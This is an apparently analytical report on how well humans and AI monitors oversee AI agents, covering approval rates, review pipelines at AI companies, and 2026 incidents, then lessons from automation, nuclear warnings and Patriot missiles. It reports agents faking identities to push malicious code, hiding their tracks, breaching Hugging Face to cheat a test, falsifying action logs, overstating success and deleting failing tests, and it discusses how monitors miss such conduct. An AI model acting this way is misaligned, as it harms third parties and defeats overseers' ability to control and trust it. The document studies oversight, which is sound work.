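AI does much better when its answer can be checked against the world. The monitor that blocked 89% of dangerous commands, for example, was looking for something fairly definite. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, a skill that sounds close to judging proposals. Each model worked on eight open-ended AI research problems. It proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one.

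Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts. It was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it could match the experts' score with less than half as much computing for experiments. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

Checkability is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the two tests also differ in other ways, so they can't prove it. In TasteVal, a bad idea produces a bad result and the model can try something else, whereas in TASTE the model has to predict what experts will value with no result to correct it. The problem in TasteVal is also set in advance, while much of the difficulty in safety research is deciding which problem is worth solving.

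In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that companies can delegate safety tasks even to AI they don't trust if performance is measured by a numerical score that is easy to verify. One such task is making a model more resistant to a fixed set of misuse attacks. People would choose what to measure, interpret surprising results and work on questions that are hard to measure, such as whether a safety technique will still work on a more capable model.

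The scheme works only if the score measures what people want. If the score is another AI's opinion, the task only looks checkable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A company that delegates such work should test the grader against outcomes that neither AI can influence. If there are none, it should treat the work as hard to check.

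## Records of oversight in everyday use and inside AI companies

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly knew which answers were wrong and could count how many people caught them. Companies that make or use AI agents also have records of what people approve, refuse and read during ordinary work. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but usually nobody knows which decisions were mistakes.

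### What users of coding agents approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its individual permission requests, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the share at 93%. If the company counted the same way both times, the refusal rate fell by more than half, perhaps because the agent improved or because people paid less attention.

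A high approval rate isn't in itself a sign of carelessness, because most requests are for harmless, routine commands. The AI monitor that can take over these approvals wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, so it approved a larger share than people do. A good reviewer should approve nearly all requests but refuse the few harmful ones, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers mostly failed to refuse those.

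Many users also let the tool take some or all actions without asking them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a typed command can.

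These unchecked sessions may matter more than the inattention of people who do get asked. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked, as the testers did, and nobody checks a quarter of sessions, the overall catch rate is about 10%, assuming dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions. Doubling the share that people catch when asked would raise the overall rate to about 20%. Using the monitor on only the unchecked sessions instead would raise it to about 31%, if the monitor catches 83% of dangerous actions. The monitor caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

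Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the monitor because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. The monitor has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto's figure isn't enough to tell how much harm the monitor prevented, because it doesn't include how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

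### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that agents did under each kind of review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the AI monitor.

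This doesn't establish that the monitor caused the difference, because both percentages describe only flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 monitored ones. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged monitored ones would contain serious harm, so the monitored sessions would be slightly worse overall. Monitored sessions have the higher overall rate of serious harm whenever the systems flag them more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if attempts the monitor blocks still trigger flags, because those sessions would add to the number flagged without adding any harm.

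People also chose their own mode. Those who turned the monitor on may have had safer projects, better backups or more experience. They may also have run longer sessions, which give an agent more chances to do damage and would make the monitor look worse than it is. In a session with manual approval, nobody may have seen the harmful command, because many users had approved whole classes of commands in advance. The comparison is between two products as people use them, so it is useful for choosing a default setting but provides little evidence of how well a person judges a command they have read.

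Anthropic could measure the monitor's own effect by switching it on for a random half of consenting users and grading a random sample of sessions from both halves, flagged or not. For now, the flagged sessions and the tester experiment have different weaknesses, but both suggest that the monitor reduces harm. It is reasonable to expect some reduction for a typical user, though the evidence doesn't support an estimate of its size.

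### Plans, single actions and finished work

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests. Part of this gap comes from dividing the work into small pieces. If each request has an independent 3% chance of being rejected, a job with 16 requests has a 39% chance of at least one rejection. People may therefore object to about as many jobs either way. But with a plan, they read one document instead of 16 requests and can object before the agent has done anything.

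Reviewing an agent's plan beforehand can't catch actions that nobody expected. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A monitor blocked the attempt, but someone reading the plan beforehand would have had no reason to object to it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users are much better placed to judge what they agreed to, because they know what they meant.

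So it makes sense to have people approve the plan and its limits, let a monitor check individual actions, and ask the person again when a dangerous action isn't clearly covered by that approval. Claude Code's auto mode does a cruder version of this, returning to asking the user after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic warned in March that switching to the monitor is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, though the approval data suggest that few people do so for long.

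People could instead review only the finished work, but then they often depend on the agent's account of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce, an AI research organisation. In around 2% of them, agents seriously overstated their success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test that it couldn't get to work. Others falsely claimed that AI reviewers had approved their changes. At a 2% rate, a developer has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one such report in 50 sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so regular users should expect to see some of these reports.

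### Handing off work, review and decisions

AI companies use the same kind of agents to build their next models. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff at these companies into three parts, which have advanced at different speeds:

| Handoff of | Anthropic | OpenAI | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | AI writes over 90% of new code and leads 26% of AI research and development | 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work in research | Set tasks, correct agents, approve results |
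| Review | People read about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | 0.001% to 0.01% of coding transcripts escalated | Read the cases that AI ranks highest |
| Decisions | Agents designed every experiment in one project | No comparable figure | Set research directions, approve major training runs and releases |

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. An AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise, correct and approve. In February 2026 the share was under 1%. (A Reuters story, KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

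Anthropic calculated the share from about 15,000 tasks in its work records and internal messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. It found no area of work that ran fully autonomously. The exact percentage deserves some caution because an AI rated AI's contribution, but a systematic bias in the ratings wouldn't easily explain growth from 1% to 26% in six months.

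Pistillo and colleagues treat the growth as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions too. The definition alone doesn't support that, because under it people still approve the result of any task that AI leads. Pistillo and colleagues also report that people still set the higher-level research directions, and that senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the important decisions about whether to go ahead or stop.

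People remain in that position partly because they are better at it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people are still better at judging what is worth working on, which findings to believe and when to give up on an idea. This advantage may be shrinking. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

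In another test, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. These figures overstate how well the models compare with people, since Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong. But both models were tested on the same selection, so the improvement between them is more informative than the comparison with people.

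According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier AI companies expect to be able to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. Until a company commits to requiring human approval, people will make those decisions only as long as the company finds it useful.

### How much agent activity people review

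KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An AI monitor checks each action before it happens. That month, it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

Other monitors read transcripts of the agents' work afterwards and flag one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, or one in 2,000. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review only about one in every one to two million.

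Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that the company escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding transcripts. That share is at least ten times Anthropic's, but the difference isn't good evidence that OpenAI is more careful, because the two figures cover different activities and dates, and a company whose monitors raise more false alarms would also escalate more.

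The figure of 50 counts only dedicated safety review. Engineers also see some of the transcripts because they direct the agents, and Anthropic's sessions are waiting for people around 80% of the time. People are still heavily involved in that sense, but directing an agent is different from checking it, and engineers are struggling to keep up with checking. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. One employee told the company about days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and Anthropic has warned that teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

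Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website and missed the rest. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so AI review adds something to human review.

### When selective review is enough

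Human review of a small share of AI activity can be enough. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading all the text these agents produced would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. Nobody had to read it all, because software could check the final proof. Most agent activity doesn't end in a proof, but if companies can find the few cases that need human review, they can still concentrate their reviewers on those.

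Suppose 20 of the 100,000 weekly flags are truly dangerous. If reviewers picked 50 flags at random, they would have about a 1% chance of reading any of the 20. If AI ranked the flags and put 90% of the dangerous ones in the top 50, the same reviewers would find 18 by reading those 50.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system of this kind for conversations with users. After each answer, Claude assesses whether the conversation involves a harmful request and gives it a priority score for human review. The system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. So a filter that uses little compute can miss many mild cases and still find most of the serious ones, at least as judged by another AI. This is less reassuring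 for agents inside the company, because a misaligned model would have a reason to give its own misconduct a low score, whereas a model has no obvious reason to protect a user who is misusing it.

The whole process works only as well as its steps do together:

share caught = share monitored × share flagged × share ranked high enough × share the reader recognises

Each factor applies to the dangerous cases that the previous step passed on. If the first three are 95%, 90% and 90%, about 77% of dangerous transcripts reach a person. If the person recognises 80% of those, the process catches 62% overall. If the person recognises only 14%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, it catches 11%. Safety reviewers expect trouble and have more time for each case, so they should do much better than the testers, but this is a guess.

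The first three factors are uncertain too. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI has reported monitoring most deployment settings rather than all of them. Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch. People could read some unflagged transcripts to look for missed problems, but finding none in a random sample of 50 would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6% have a problem. In a week with 50 million transcripts, almost three million could still have one.

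### A sudden backlog

Even a good ranking could fail when many serious cases arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reviewers who handle 50 a week would need 100 weeks, almost two years, to get through them all. If the agents kept producing 200 flags a week that needed human review, the backlog would grow by 150 a week.

Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could review more than the usual 50 flags a week. If each review takes an hour, 125 people could clear 5,000 flags in a 40-hour week. Many of the flags would probably have the same cause, so a person might understand the incident after reading ten of them. Most importantly, a company can pause the agents before reading the flags. The danger is that it lets them continue while it works out whether the flags are real.

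Delays matter even in normal weeks. Anthropic says people almost always complete their reviews within a week of a transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. That is fast enough to find a pattern of bad behaviour, but an agent can do a lot of irreversible damage in an afternoon. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report three delays: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. Longer delays may tempt a company to let AI resolve the flags as well, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

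### Testing the people who review flags

Nobody has publicly tested how well the human reviewers at the end of this process do their job. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in agent transcripts to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated its layers of AI summaries or the human review that follows them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

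Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a change that adds a hidden backdoor to a program, throughout the agents' activity and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people. US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons in their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know.

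A company would learn more by also planting some flaws directly among the 50 transcripts that people read. Otherwise, if the monitors catch and block nearly everything, too few flaws reach the reviewers to test them. Five planted cases a week would increase the reviewers' workload by 10%. After six weeks there would be about 30 cases, just enough to show a catch rate above 90% if reviewers missed none. Reviewers who suspect a test tend to be more careful, so their catch rate in ordinary work would probably be lower than the measured one.

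An average rate of automation can hide lines of research that have been handed over entirely to AI. If AI leads 26% of tasks, it could be leading about a quarter of the tasks in every line of research, or all the tasks in about a quarter of them. In the second case, people would already be only approving the output at each stage of some research. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest reporting automation for each type of task, marking any line of research in which AI leads every task, and disclosing how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone.

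Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have had limited means of checking them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied only on Anthropic's own document. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The evaluators had also planned to verify how much computing power goes to safety, which Anthropic had put at about 6% of its research computing in a sample week, but this check was dropped partway through.

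Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators with that access could plant flaws themselves and publish the share that people catch, which would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

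## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

In 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had gone beyond their tasks and interfered with the computer systems of real people and organisations. As unplanned tests of human oversight, these incidents are evidence of who notices a real problem, how long people take to act, and whether they have the power to stop the agent. In most cases, the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, for which developers had switched off safeguards found in the models ordinary customers use.

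### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests whether agents can break into practice networks and find a hidden piece of data. In July 2026 it ran 122 of these tests on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

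In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. Changes to such programs take effect only once a maintainer accepts them. The agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change anyway.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that the change was harmless. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Demir had found the project while looking for software to help with, and that the counterarguments made him doubt himself. He didn't know that he was arguing with an AI. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help evaluate it, and the maintainer then closed the request. Running the code was a better check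 than judging whose arguments were more convincing, because an author's persuasiveness doesn't change what the code does.

Neither Demir nor the maintainer could stop the agent itself. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless, considered coming back under a new identity, and tried to get the login details it needed to accept the change without the maintainer. AISI could have stopped the agent at any time but didn't know what was happening.

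AISI found out on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25, so it went unnoticed for about three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran. The agent's use of Tor triggered the alert, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

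AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. That seems true of the code change. If Demir had picked a different project, the maintainer would have had to find the malicious code alone. The maintainer might still have refused the change, so the case is good evidence that human review can work under pressure, but not that it usually does.

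AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs without that fault. OpenAI (2026) adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the evidence so far is mixed. The conditions were unusual, so the rate of ten runs in 122 can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use. These caveats matter less for what the case shows about human oversight, because the maintainer had to recognise bad code whatever the agent believed.

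### From alert to stop

Pistillo and colleagues quote timings for a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A monitor built to detect misbehaviour flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. About 89% of the total time therefore passed after the review began, and instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes.

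Pistillo and colleagues infer from public information that reviewers are expected either to dismiss a false alarm quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that target applied here, stopping the run took five times as long as the target allowed.

There can be good reasons for such a delay, since a reviewer may need to work out whether the flag is real, find the person responsible for the run and preserve the evidence. Whether to pause the agent in the meantime depends on how the work lost to false alarms compares with the damage the agent could do. Suppose nine flags in ten are false alarms and each pause holds up a run for an hour. A company that pauses before investigating then loses nine hours of harmless work for each real case it stops early. That is a small loss if the agent could do serious damage in 2.5 hours, but a large one if the worst it could do is waste some computing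 power.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that, without waiting for a person, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human when a classifier detects an attempt to escape a testing environment. As long as the classifier recognises the attempt, a slow reviewer delays the work but doesn't prolong the danger.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

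A fast review doesn't help if the reviewer decides to let the agent continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were apparently impossible.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. OpenAI's technical report says that around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a software storage service. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced an alert from a security tool to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights. On July 5, after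 the storage service had failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline that day, made repairs and let the tests resume on July 7.

The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A human review that takes a day or more is too slow to stop an intrusion like this.

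OpenAI's staff had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but not enough epistemic access. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

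Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI took the storage service offline on July 5, but agents found a new way out within about a day of the tests restarting. The company would probably have had to keep the tests off until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to Calcalist, citing Reuters. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI investigated, found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and began containing them. It shut down the last known version of the models involved on July 29.

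Containment therefore took one day counting from the July 19 alert, but 23 days counting from the one on June 27. A company can make its published response times look much better by counting from the alert that people finally acted on, so it should also report earlier alerts about the same behaviour.

The June 27 alert, the start of the intrusion, and the first day of the unsanctioned behaviour at AISI all fell on Saturdays. That could easily be a coincidence, but agents also run on weekends, so a company that relies on human review needs enough people with the authority to stop them then, including at night.

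### Investigators who depended on AI

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Activity fell on July 12 largely because many runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so it doesn't establish why staff missed the earlier warnings.

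Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and had to oversee its work. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. They noticed no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. They also judged that they couldn't have investigated on this scale in the time available without AI. The displacement argument applies to investigating an incident as well as to preventing one.

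Even the raw records were not completely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the recorded result of an action differ from what actually happened. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records. Still, an auditor who compares an agent's summary with its log should get the log from a system the agent can't reach.

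### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

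The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. In another, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Nobody intervened in any of the incidents during the runs.

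Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, and now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led it to treat the run as a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. A human who judges an agent mainly by its stated reasons could be misled in the same way as the monitor that reads reasoning, so reviewers should look at what the agent did before reading its reasons.

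The first search had also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### Comparing the cases

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's agents started editing a German wiki on May 24, 2026. A volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting their pages, but the agents put up backups. Like the maintainer in the AISI case, the moderator could undo what the agents did but couldn't switch them off. On June 21, apparently human visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

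| Case | Detected by | Time to review | Time to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | Security monitoring, after about three days; a student spotted the malicious code | Minutes after the alert | Within an hour of the alert | Maintainer refused the code; no known harm |
| OpenAI case disclosed in September | Misbehaviour monitor, within 15 minutes | 3 minutes after the flag | 2.5 hours after review began | OpenAI stopped the run |
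| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's security tool on June 27 and again on July 19 | Responders investigated both alerts | 23 days from the first alert, one day from the second | Agents had already broken into Hugging Face |
| German wiki | A volunteer moderator, in June | Unknown | About four weeks after the first edit | Agents stopped editing |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Later searches of transcripts | Up to about seven months after the run | Runs had already ended | Agents had accessed real systems |

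In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". The table largely supports this, since the one case with a monitor built to detect misbehaviour was detected by far the fastest. But the failure after the June 27 alert at OpenAI was different, because the monitoring worked and people decided to let the run continue.

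### Why incidents can't give a catch rate

The table includes only incidents that people noticed and made public, so it can't be used to estimate what share of incidents people catch. Ten disclosed incidents could be all that happened, or 1% of a thousand.

Incident reports also depend on what companies disclose. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Incident reports can make oversight look better than it is because companies may not disclose failures, or worse than it is because an action that a monitor or a person stops before it does any harm rarely becomes a public incident.

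The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, describes outside researchers who started with an open question about whether there was evidence of other AI agents on the internet, and found traces of agents working through an OpenAI proxy. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes the results will seem to have more incidents than one that never checks, so incident counts are a poor way to compare companies.

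A systematic search of past runs gives a better estimate of how often people catch incidents, because it can also find those that nobody noticed at the time. By this measure, Anthropic's staff caught none of the four known incidents as they happened. Four is a small sample, though, and people who catch half of all such incidents would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The tests also had no live monitoring, which Anthropic has since introduced. The searches may have missed other incidents. Anthropic designed its largest search already knowing what the known incidents looked like, so finding them again is only weak evidence that the search would have found a different kind.

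## Lessons from nuclear command, aviation and driving

There have been too few AI incidents so far to show how often people catch a failing system, but engineers have used people as the last check on automatic machines for decades. Official investigators and scholars have worked out what some of those people saw, how much time they had and what they could do.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered factories and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare emergencies. Taking over demands more skill than usual because something is already wrong, but an operator who has watched a computer run a chemical plant for months has lost the fine timing that manual control needs. They may make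 the process swing back and forth, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but in an emergency operators don't have that time.

Watching for faults is no easier. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions, which is why Bainbridge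 called monitoring them "an impossible task".

The first people to supervise automatic plants had learned to run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Future engineers who review AI agents' code could likewise lack the skill of writing code themselves.

### A false missile warning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet bunker where staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. The satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana triggered the false warnings.

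The satellites could give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes' warning of an attack, compared with 15 from ground radar. Petrov therefore had to judge the alarm about 15 minutes before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, and the General Staff was apparently already asking him for information. He reported a false alarm. He didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites and knew that the radar showed nothing unusual.

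If he was wrong, his country could lose half its warning time. He was right, but investigators still examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service.

Petrov's judgement was valuable, but he probably didn't prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. Several command centres above his would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. According to the think tank Chatham House, his report had the more modest effect of heading off a possible preliminary command that would have prepared the forces for a launch order.

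### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

The unit that shot down the Tornado was working alone because vital parts of its communications equipment hadn't arrived. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the newly trained operators destroyed it 25 km away, believing they were defending themselves. A real missile flying at a kilometre a second would have been 25 seconds from hitting them. They could have held their fire, but they might have been killed if the system was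 right.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders then added a human check by putting the launchers on standby, so that they could take a second look before any shot. When interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18. The officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do. An approval gate for an AI agent can fail in the same way if the approver misunderstands what approving will do.

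Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about automatic mode in 1992. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft after 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles.

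Their trust is easier to understand given how rarely the system made a fatal mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot units shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. But they fired at only nine real ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. The 18% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to allow a shot. Similarly, an AI agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust it on the rare occasions when it proposes something drastic.

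A board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the units to request it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

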